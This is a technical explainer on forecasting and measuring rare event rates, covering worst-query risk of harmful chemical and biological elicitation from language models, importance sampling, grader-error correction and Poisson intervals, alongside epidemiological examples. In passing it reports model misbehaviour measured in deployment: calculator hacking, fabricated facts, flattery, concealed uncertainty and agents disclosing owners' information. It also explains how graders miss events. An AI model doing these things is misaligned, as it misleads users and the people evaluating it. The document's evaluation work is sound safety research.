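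The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel family, has a tail that is straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues expected a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This is only a plausible guess, so the evidence for the method has to come from tests.

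### How accurate the extrapolation has been

Most of Jones's team work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For their main tests, they had a language model write 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on each of 19 topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as an evaluation set to forecast the worst-query risk in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024.

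The researchers usually measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because they could compute it exactly in a single pass through the model. This probability doesn't include other wordings of the same information. For behaviour frequency, they measured the probability of a key word in that sentence.

They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the mean absolute error in powers of ten, with the same error as a multiplicative factor in brackets.

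| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (5,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (300) |

The line underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than it appears.

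The line clearly beat the baseline, but its typical error was still large, a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The mean error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to about 1.3 with 1,000.

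A smaller test came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing the key word anywhere. The mean error for worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest elicitation probability in deployment would equal the highest in the evaluation set gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 3. However, these probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred replies, which left less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

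In all these tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution. The results therefore show how well the method works when the number of queries increases, but not how well it works when people ask different things.

Schwarzer and Niekum obtained worse results with real prompts. They used toxic prompts from WildChat and forecast the highest probability, for any prompt in a set, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050 prompts.

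They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail stays straight out to the size of the deployment and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that cause the highest risk. In their example, only one prompt in a hundred million is likely to get a model to do something it should refuse. A million evaluation prompts would most likely include none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the evaluation would then describe only the more common prompts. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries on a topic from the same instructions, so they may have had fewer of these unusual prompts.

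Random noise, by contrast, tends to make the forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that with ten points and the i/(m + 1) rule, the forecast is too high on average even if the tail is perfectly straight. This fits the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found in most of their tests, but their result on toxic prompts shows that users cannot rely on the method to overestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned models to make the highest risk scores follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks. A developer who did this would have to re-estimate the model's other event rates, since the training could change those too.

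### Importance sampling

Extrapolation never observes the rare event. Importance sampling does, by drawing samples from a different distribution in which the event is more common and giving each sample a weight that corrects for the change. Let f(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and g(x) the probability that an altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply contains the event and 0 otherwise. The rate under the original model is

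Σ f(x)h(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × h(x)

because g(x) cancels. The right-hand side is the average of [f(x)/g(x)] × h(x) over replies from the altered model. An analyst can therefore sample k replies from the altered model, add up f(x)/g(x) for those that contain the event, and divide by k.

Suppose the original model can give two harmful replies to a query, with a combined probability of one in 10,000. The altered model gives each of them 10% of the time.

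| Harmful reply | f(x) | g(x) | Weight | Expected number in 500 samples | Sum of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 50 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 50 | 0.01 |

The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 0.0001. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would produce 0.05 harmful replies on average.

The method works only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. If it never gave reply B, the estimate would be 0.00008 however many samples the analyst took. Giving B a very small probability causes almost as much trouble. If g(B) were 0.0000002, the weight of B would be 100. About 9,999 runs in 10,000 would miss B and give an estimate near 0.00008, and the remaining run would give about 0.2. The method would still be correct on average, but nearly every estimate would be too low.

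Grading errors can also greatly inflate the estimate. In the example, harmless replies have an average weight of about 1.25 because the altered model gives them less often than the original does. If the grader labelled one of them harmful, the error would add about 1.25/500, or 0.0025, to the estimate, which is 25 times the true rate.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input from a specified distribution would make a particular token the model's most probable next token. They used the model's gradients to find input tokens that favoured the target, sampled inputs containing those tokens more often, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. The true rates ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and they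 limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

Importance sampling beat both direct sampling and methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activations. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true rates, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those true rates in practice. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates for the rarest tokens were often zero because the search had found no input that produced them. The experiments covered only single tokens and strings of independent tokens, so they are weak evidence about harmful conversations.

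Angell and colleagues keep the query fixed and look for rare replies. They create the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour. Too small a shift produces few harmful replies, but too large a shift produces replies that the original would almost never give. To keep the two models close, they can blend the models' predictions at each token or switch back to the original partway through a reply. They choose the settings using a tenth of the queries, then apply them to all the queries.

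For the 313 harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. They report that, across their tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 could be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

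An accurate estimate for one query may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used another language model to reword 309 of the requests 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target models. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the most harmful rewording. Comparing the original with the worst of 25 versions overstates the typical change. Still, because wording can matter this much, an event rate has to average over many real queries.

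That average can still miss rare kinds of query, because importance sampling over replies helps only with rare replies. An analyst may therefore also need to extrapolate across queries. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates in place of the fixed sentences Jones and colleagues used. This requires access to the model's parameters, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

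### Reaching a rare event in stages

A small probability can also be written as a product of larger ones. Suppose one prompt in ten gets a reply of more than 1,000 tokens, one in ten of those gets more than 2,000, one in ten of those gets more than 4,000, and one in ten of those gets more than 8,000. The probability of a reply of more than 8,000 tokens is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 prompts at each stage, about 100 pass each time. Sampling 4,000 prompts directly would give an average of 0.4 replies of more than 8,000 tokens.

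Finding 1,000 prompts that have already passed the previous stage is difficult. Researchers usually start from the few that passed, make small random changes and keep the versions that still pass. These versions resemble each other, so they provide less information than 1,000 independent prompts would. The method also needs a score that measures progress towards the event, and such a score may not exist for a type of failure that appears without warning.

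Parulekar and Liu applied this staged method to the internal activations of the same small transformers that Wu and Hilton used. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it matched or beat the existing methods. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, one of Wu and Hilton's activation methods did better because it tended to overestimate. The staged method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and Parulekar and Liu attribute some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail.

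In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of very long or repetitive replies using only the target model's replies. They generate prompts by turning random numbers into tokens with the help of a second, open model, then work in stages towards the extreme replies. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the probabilities apply to these artificial prompts and vary substantially with the choice of second model, so they can't serve as predicted event rates for real traffic. Eshra and colleagues describe them as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

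### Checking a method where events can still be counted

An analyst can test an extrapolation by fitting it to a small part of the data and forecasting the rest. With measurements for 100,000 queries, for example, the analyst can fit the line to random sets of 1,000 and forecast the highest elicitation probability among the remaining queries. Repeating this with sets of 100 shows how quickly the error grows with the distance of the forecast. The queries should be real. Leaving whole topics or later months out of the fitted sets is also worthwhile, because a purely random split puts every common kind of query in both the fitted and held-out sets.

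Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and their predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the second group had other versions in the first. The test therefore gives little evidence of how accurate the predictions would be for requests on new subjects.

An analyst can check importance sampling estimates by sampling directly on queries where the event is more common. If the event has a probability of one in 1,000, then 10,000 replies will contain about ten events, enough to reveal a large error. The analyst can also repeat the estimate with a differently altered model. If the two estimates disagree, or if one or two replies supply most of the total weight, at least one of the altered models is probably missing some of the ways the event can happen.

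The comparison becomes misleading near the limit of direct sampling. Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. If a request's true probability of a harmful reply is one in 100,000, there is about a 10% chance that 10,000 samples contain at least one. The direct estimate is then at least one in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, and an accurate importance sampling estimate would look too low in comparison. Their estimate of 5 in a trillion is far below anything 10,000 samples could confirm.

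More computing can extend the check to rarer events, but only up to a limit. Wu and Hilton ran their small models on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates. At a rate of one in a billion, that sample would contain only about four events, so the rate they treated as true could easily be off by half.

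## Counting the observed events

A predicted rate can differ from an observed rate because the prediction is wrong or because the two measure different things. A count of every hospital stay for asthma will not match a prediction of first asthma diagnoses, however good the model is. The analyst therefore has to calculate the observed rate using the same definitions as the predicted rate.

### One definition of the event

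Delphi-2M predicts the first record of each diagnosis, so depression recorded for one person at ages 30, 41 and 55 counts as one event, at age 30. UK Biobank gives the earliest report of each disease from GP records, hospital admissions, the death registry and participants' self-reports. For the Danish test, Shmatko and colleagues kept only each person's first record of each diagnosis, translated codes from before 1995 into the current system, and dropped codes that do not appear in the UK Biobank data.

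Events with matching codes can still differ. The Danish register covers hospital admissions, so it can miss a disease that GPs usually treat. It also begins in 1977. Someone who developed a disease in 1970 and first went to hospital with it in 1985 would appear as a new case in 1985. A long stretch of records before the test period makes such errors less common.

Every occurrence in a chatbot's replies counts as an event, so one user can supply many. Williams and colleagues' graders labeled only the last reply in each sampled conversation. If the graders had searched whole conversations after release, the observed rates would have risen for reasons unrelated to the forecast.

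### Person-time at risk

Suppose researchers count first diagnoses of type 2 diabetes over ten years, from the start of 2015 to the end of 2024.

| Person | History | Years at risk | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Joins at the start, gets the diagnosis after 6 years | 6 | 1 |
| B | Joins at the start, dies of a heart attack after 3 years | 3 | 0 |
| C | Joins after 4 years, stays healthy to the end | 6 | 0 |
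| D | Joins after 2 years, gets the diagnosis 3 years later | 3 | 1 |
| E | Already has diabetes at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 2 |

The observed incidence is 2/18, or 0.11 per person-year.

C and D are late entries. If C had died in 2017, C would never have joined, so the researchers could not have recorded that death. Epidemiologists call this period before entry immortal time. Counting C and D from 2015 would add six years in which no event of theirs could have been recorded, and lower the rate to 0.083. UK Biobank recruited people aged 37 to 73 and has no deaths from before recruitment, so a death rate for 45-year-olds should exclude participants who joined at 60.

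C's follow-up ends without a diagnosis, which statisticians call censoring. Counting C's time up to that point assumes that follow-up doesn't end for reasons related to risk, the same assumption made about the records used to train MOTOR. If people tend to drop out of the records when they move into nursing homes, just before a dementia diagnosis, the observed dementia rate will be too low.

Simpler denominators are often good enough for rare diseases. To calculate an age and sex baseline, Shmatko and colleagues divided the cases in each one-year age bracket by the number of participants minus the deaths so far. As they describe it, this denominator still includes people who already have the disease. The calculated rate is therefore 2% too low if 2% of them have it, and 40% too low if 40% do.

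The observed rate in the calibration curves is the share of people who became cases within a five-year age band, divided by five. If 10% become cases at evenly spread times, those people are at risk for only 2.5 years on average. Average exposure across the whole group is 4.75 years instead of five, so the calculated rate is 5% too low. If one in a thousand become cases, the rate is 0.05% too low.

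### Deaths from other causes

Person B stopped adding exposure on the day of the fatal heart attack, so the death did not distort the diabetes rate. But it did lower the share of people who are ever diagnosed with diabetes. Rates and cumulative risks therefore need different comparisons.

If a disease has a constant rate λ and death from other causes has a constant rate μ, the probability of getting the disease within time t is

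λ/(λ + μ) × [1 − exp(−(λ + μ)t)]

The bracket is the chance that either event happens by time t, and the fraction is the chance that the disease comes first. If 10,000 elderly people have a dementia rate of 0.02 per year and a death rate of 0.05, the formula gives 21.5% over 20 years, or about 2,150 cases. The formula that ignores death, 1 − exp(−λt), gives 33%. The group accumulates only about 107,600 person-years before dementia or death, so dividing the 2,150 cases by those person-years gives the original rate of 0.02 per year.

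A model that predicted 0.02 per year would therefore be right. An analyst who converted that rate to a 33% risk and compared it with the observed 21.5% would wrongly conclude that the model overpredicts. Over one year the two formulas give 1.98% and 1.93%, so the choice between them barely matters. For longer periods, the analyst should compare predicted rates with observed rates, or compare the observed share with the share in simulated futures in which people can die.

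### Replies, conversations and users

Estimating a rate per reply requires a uniform sample of replies. Sampling conversations or users instead, and then one reply from each, gives more weight to replies from short conversations or from users with few replies. Suppose 90 conversations have 2 replies each and 10 have 50, and the model misbehaves in 0.1% of replies in the short conversations and 1% in the long ones. The rate across all replies is about 0.76%, but picking a conversation at random and then one of its replies gives an expected rate of 0.19%.

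| What the analyst measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all replies with misbehaviour | 0.76% |
| Share when sampling one reply per conversation | 0.19% |
| Share of conversations with at least one case | 4.1% |

All three are correct answers to different questions. Williams and colleagues sampled individual messages for their main forecasts, but for their test on WildChat they regenerated the last reply in each of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, so a short chat counted as much as a long one. This could explain some of the difference in accuracy between the two sources.

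Social media companies also have to choose what to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Pinterest counts views rather than posts because a post may get many views or none.

### Fixing the window and the procedure

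An analyst who chooses the measurement period after seeing the data can choose one that favors the forecast, even unintentionally. In the long-term test of Delphi-2M, Shmatko and colleagues made predictions from records up to 1 July 2020, skipped a year, and counted diagnoses from 1 July 2021 to 1 July 2022. The Danish test had the same design, with predictions from the start of 2016 and diagnoses counted in 2017.

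The one-year gap between prediction and counting makes the test harder because it leaves out many diagnoses that come within weeks of an acute illness or refine an earlier diagnosis. Predicting these is of little use. But the gap also makes the predictions out of date. If a disease's rate doubles with every ten years of age, it will be about 7% higher when counting starts and 11% higher by the middle of the window. The analyst should therefore update people's ages and remove anyone who died or got the diagnosis during the gap.

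For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed a window from 7 to 21 days after release (12 to 26 March 2026), which covered about 700,000 conversations. Skipping the first week presumably avoids the unusual traffic that follows a launch. The choice of weeks can matter a lot, since in earlier releases the median variation in misbehaviour rates within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods.

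The researchers publicly registered their forecasts, categories, window and scoring rule on 6 March. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts without changing the categories or the window. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were blind to them, although not all were made before the release.

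After looking at the results, the researchers found two mistakes in what they had registered. They had miscopied the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. Correcting the other mistake also strengthened a baseline. Because the registered version was public, readers can see that both corrections made the researchers' own method look worse by comparison.

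The grader and its underlying model also have to stay fixed, because a model update can change the labels even if the instructions stay the same. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking throughout.

### Correcting for grader error

A fixed grader still makes mistakes. Its sensitivity, r, is the share of real events it flags. Its false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless replies it flags, and specificity is 1 − f. If the true rate is θ, the measured rate is

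m = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, the sensitivity is 80%, and the grader raises one false alarm per 10,000 harmless replies. In 100,000 replies, the grader flags 8 of the 10 real events and about 10 harmless replies, so the measured rate is about 18. The correction subtracts the 10 false alarms and divides the remaining 8 by 0.8 (strictly 0.7999), which gives 10. The table shows the same grader at other true rates, all per 100,000 replies.

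| True rate | Real events flagged | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 10 | 810 |

Missed events can lower the measured rate by at most 20%, but false alarms can make a very low rate look many times higher. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity acceptable. Dobi and colleagues also distrust sudden rises until someone has relabelled the sample and experts have checked the most influential cases. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, but apply the correction once the false alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, as it does in the example, where it is more than half.

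### How a shared grader hides error

Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the comparison consistent, but it can also make a bad forecast look good. If the true rate is 1 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 after release, the grader in the example gives rates of 10.8 and 18. A forecast that is too low by a factor of 10 then appears too low by a factor of only 1.7. False alarms cause this because they add the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Missed events lower both rates by the same proportion, so their effect cancels in the ratio.

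The measured rates limit this effect because, apart from chance, a grader's false alarm rate can't exceed the rate at which it flags replies. The simulation's measured rate for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000, so that grader's false alarm rate on those replies was probably not much higher. For fabricated facts, the measured rates were 127.2 and 322.3, so false alarms could have been much more common. If 100 per 100,000 were false alarms and the sensitivity were 80%, the true rates would be about 34 and 278, and the error would be a factor of 8 instead of 2.5. I chose those error rates only for illustration, and Williams and colleagues report that OpenAI had already validated its graders. Still, they present their rates as the output of a fixed and possibly imperfect procedure, and a close match between two such outputs is weaker evidence than a close match between true rates.

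An outside researcher who cannot see a model's reasoning may measure a different event from the one the developer counts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) forecast production rates from WildChat with and without showing the grader the model's reasoning. When the grader could not see the reasoning, the average multiplicative error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

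A grader may also be lenient towards models from its own developer. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern about their comparison of 15 models from four companies. The ranking hardly changed with an older OpenAI model, o3, as the grader, but both graders came from OpenAI, so this is only limited evidence against such leniency.

### The uncertainty of the correction

The correction is exact only if the analyst knows r and f. In practice, people label a calibration set of replies and the analyst compares their labels with the grader's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, which in the notation used here is

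[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of replies the grader labelled, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless replies and real events in the calibration set. For rare events, the term with n₀ is usually the largest. In the example, grading 700,000 replies contributes a standard error of about 2 per 100,000, while a calibration set with 10,000 harmless replies contributes about 12.5 per 100,000, which is more than the rate being estimated.

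A sample of 10,000 harmless replies contains one false alarm on average. There is a 37% chance that it contains none, which gives a corrected rate of 22.5 per 100,000, and a 37% chance that it contains exactly one, which gives the right answer of 10 per 100,000. With two or more, the corrected rate is zero or negative. Reducing the standard error from estimating the false-alarm rate to about 1 per 100,000 would take more than a million harmless replies with human labels.

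*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this limit at a much higher rate. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In the calibration set, the model correctly classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore had to set the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate was below 3.2%. To calculate intervals, they repeatedly resampled the papers and drew new values of sensitivity and specificity each time, so the intervals included the uncertainty from all three.

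Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide the calibration labels between harmless replies and real events. In the example, their rule gives about 120 harmless replies for every real event. If people can label only a fixed number of replies, they can use those labels to calibrate a grader or count the events themselves. Lee and colleagues derive a condition, based on the grader's accuracy, for when using the grader is more precise than counting by hand. With 80% sensitivity, the true rate must be more than about twice the false alarm rate, or 21 per 100,000 in the example. None of the seven language models they tested as judges of chatbot comparisons met the condition, although one did on an easier task.

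### When the error rates carry over

Precision, the share of flags that are real, changes as events become more or less common, even when sensitivity and the false alarm rate stay the same. In the example, precision is 44% when the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and 7% when it is 1 per 100,000. An analyst who measured precision after release and applied it to the forecast would estimate a rate of 4.8 per 100,000 instead of 1. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested the Rogan–Gladen correction with calibration data that had the wrong share of positives, and the correction's average bias stayed below 0.007. The paper's own method was off by up to 0.14, although it needs fewer human labels when the shares match.

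The correction fails if the grader behaves differently on the new replies. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured r − f for language models that graded answers to exam questions. For one grader on biology questions, r − f was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one calibration for both models in such a case can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. In simulations, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one when the difference in r − f was large enough.

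This is a bigger worry for the previous-rate baseline, which comes from another model's replies, than for a forecast and its outcome, where the same model writes both sets of replies. Fiedler recommends checking r − f separately for each model, but that isn't enough for rare events. The grader in the example has a high r − f of 0.80, and its false alarms still outnumber the real events it finds.

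If a grader flags nothing, the measured rate is zero and the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on agents that carry out transactions for users, includes such a case. Only human labels can then show whether the grader missed every failure or the model never failed. The study also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 20% refers to patterns of failure, so it gives only a rough idea of how many individual replies the grader misses.

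### Labelling the suspicious cases more often

If events occur in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a uniform sample of 7,000 replies would contain only 0.7 events on average. Stratified labelling divides the replies into groups, or strata, by how suspicious they look, and people label a larger share of the more suspicious ones. As in importance sampling, each labelled reply gets a weight, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number of replies labelled in it.

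Suppose 700,000 replies contain 70 real events. The grader flags 126 replies, 56 of them correctly, and a separate risk score marks 7,000 of the unflagged replies as suspicious.

| Stratum | Replies | Labelled | Weight | Events found | Estimated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 126 | 126 | 1 | 56 | 56 |
| Unflagged but suspicious | 7,000 | 3,500 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| The rest | 692,874 | 3,500 | 198 | 0 | 0 |
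| Total | 700,000 | 7,126 | | 62 | 68 |

The estimate is 68/700,000, or 9.7 per 100,000. Without the weights it would be 62/7,126, or 870 per 100,000. Labelling every flagged reply removes the false alarms without an estimate of f, and requires 126 labels instead of a million. The events the grader missed are harder to count. A single event among the labelled replies in the last stratum would add 198 to the total and raise the estimate to 38 per 100,000. If the risk score were poor and most of the missed events were in that stratum, the estimate would usually be too low.

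Pinterest uses a continuous version of this. Dobi and colleagues make the chance of choosing a post proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, and divide by that chance when they calculate the rate. The constant ensures that a post with a very low score can still be chosen. Because the score is never used as a label, a change in the scoring model tends to make the estimate noisier without biasing it.

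Uneven weights reduce precision. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each item's weight. In the example it is about 3,600, half the number of labels. For rare events, Dobi and colleagues treat the number of positives in the sample as the tighter constraint, and by that measure the stratified sample is far better than a uniform one, with 62 positives instead of 0.7. They also estimate the labeller's error rates on a subsample drawn the same way, because errors may be more common in high-risk content. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a way to reach rarer misbehaviour but have not yet tried it.

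Estimating the number of events from labeled samples requires the size of each stratum as well as the labels. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people checked 600 posts that a language model had flagged for disclosing information about the agent's owner, and confirmed 463. They also found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged posts. The paper calls 6/361, or 1.7%, the false negative rate, but that is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure. The false negative rate is the share of disclosures that the model missed, which depends on the share of all posts it flagged. If it flagged 10%, it would have missed about 16% of disclosures, and if it flagged 1%, about 68%.

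## Testing one predicted rate against one count

A forecast of 1 misbehaviour per 100,000 replies means that 5 events are expected in 500,000 replies. If the analyst counts 16, the forecast may have been too low, or the extra events may be due to chance. Even a correct forecast usually differs from the count, so the analyst has to work out how large a gap is likely to arise by chance.

### The observed-to-expected ratio

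The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events counted divided by the number predicted. The predicted number is the predicted rate multiplied by the exposure or, if each person has a separate predicted probability, the sum of those probabilities. In the example, the ratio is 16/5, or 3.2. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too low.

If events occur independently and each is rare, the count follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected count is μ, the probability of exactly k events is exp(−μ)μᵏ/k!. The variance equals the mean, so a count typically differs from μ by about √μ.

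The exact Poisson interval contains every value of μ for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. Ahn and Jeong (2015), in *Correction*, a note on their study of deaths among Korean emergency responders, give the equations for its limits. For 16 events and a 95% interval, they are

P(16 or more events, if μ = L) = 0.025

P(16 or fewer events, if μ = U) = 0.025

Solving numerically gives L = 9.15 and U = 25.98. Dividing both by the 5 expected events gives an interval for the ratio of about 1.8 to 5.2. The interval excludes 1, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If the forecast were right, the probability of 16 or more events would be 0.00007.

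An interval that includes 1 can still be weak evidence of accuracy. If 2 events occur when 5 were expected, the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.4 and its interval runs from 0.05 to 1.4, so the forecast could be exactly right or 20 times too high.

### How many events are needed

An approximation is more convenient for planning. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about 1/√n, where n is the number of events, so the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by exp(1.96/√n) to the ratio multiplied by exp(1.96/√n). For the 16 events, this gives 2.0 to 5.2, close to the exact result. The approximation is less accurate for very small counts. With 3 events, the approximate lower limit for μ is 0.97 and the exact one is 0.62. *Association between radiotherapy laterality and cardiovascular disease mortality*, a study of men with breast cancer, uses exact intervals for this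 reason.

To fix the ratio within a factor f, the analyst sets exp(1.96/√n) equal to f and solves for n:

n = (1.96 / log f)²

This gives about 8 events for a factor of 2, 23 for a factor of 1.5 and 115 for a factor of 1.2. Dividing these counts by the event rate gives the exposure needed, in replies or person-years.

| Event rate | Within a factor of 2 | Within 1.5 | Within 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
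| 1 in 100 | 800 | 2,300 | 11,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 115,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 230,000 | 1.15 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800,000 | 2.3 million | 11.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 8 million | 23 million | 115 million |

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* gives a version that also works for common events, N = (1 − φ)/(φ × SE²), where φ is the probability of the event and SE is the target standard error of the log ratio. For rare events, 1 − φ is almost 1, so the formula reduces to the one above. At a rate of one in ten, it gives a sample size 10% smaller than the formula above.

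The 1.93 million Danes in the Delphi-2M test contribute at most about 1.9 million person-years in one year. A disease with a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year would produce about 19 cases, enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted cases within a factor of 1.6, while a disease with a rate of 1 in a million would produce about two cases. Many tests of medical prediction models on new data are too small to give reliable answers, according to Riley's *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, which recommends calculating the sample size needed for each model and setting.

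### When the forecast is also a count

So far the expected number has had no uncertainty of its own. That is reasonable for a rate that Delphi-2M outputs directly, but a forecast from deployment simulation is itself a count of labelled replies. If it rests on K simulated events, the standard error of the log ratio becomes

√(1/n + 1/K)

Suppose the forecast of 1 per 100,000 came from 2 events in 200,000 simulated replies. The standard error rises from 0.25 to 0.75, and the interval for the ratio of 3.2 widens to 0.7 to 14. The same 16 events are no longer enough to show that the model's simulated rate was wrong, because the simulation could easily have produced 2 events by luck.

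A forecast based on 10 simulated events is uncertain by a factor of 1.9, however many real replies the analyst checks. When the simulation and the real sample contain equal numbers of events, each needs twice as many as in the calculation above, or 16 events for a factor of 2.

Some errors are too large for either source of chance to explain. If the calculator hacking forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 simulated replies, it was based on roughly three events. With 700,000 real replies, the interval around the 21-fold error would run from about 7 to 65.

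### No events at all

A count of zero gives a ratio of zero and no standard error, but it still sets an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is λ, the probability of no events in n replies is exp(−nλ). This probability is 0.05 when λ = 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time.

If 200,000 replies contain no events, the upper limit on the rate is 1.5 per 100,000. To show that a rate is below one in a million, the analyst needs three million replies with no events. If the grader misses some real events, the analyst needs more replies. For a grader that finds 80% of real events, the upper limit after n replies with no detected events rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n.

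Sheahan and Carroll use the same calculation for their WildChat test, where a rate of about 3 per 100,000 gives a 95% chance of at least one event in 100,000 replies. They describe the lowest rate they can estimate as 1 per 100,000, or a single event in that sample. The exact interval for a single event runs from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000, so the true rate could be 40 times lower or more than five times higher.

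Whether a count of zero is evidence against a forecast depends on how many events the forecast implied. The probability of seeing no events is 0.7% if the forecast implied 5 and 61% if it implied 0.5, so in the second case a count of zero provides almost no evidence about the forecast.

### The detectable-rate threshold

The lowest rate that OpenAI's audit could expect to detect comes from a stricter version of the zero-event limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit needed 10 occurrences to find a new kind of misbehaviour and that there were at most 10 new kinds. They set the threshold rate so that there was at most a 5% chance that any kind above it would appear fewer than 10 times.

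The probability that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. Allowing each kind a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times therefore keeps the total at or below 5%, even if the kinds tend to occur together. The threshold is the rate at which

P(9 or fewer events) = 0.05/10 = 0.005

A Poisson count meets this condition when its mean is 20.0. Dividing that mean by about 700,000 replies gives a rate of 2.86 per 100,000. Repeating the calculation under other assumptions shows how the result depends on them.

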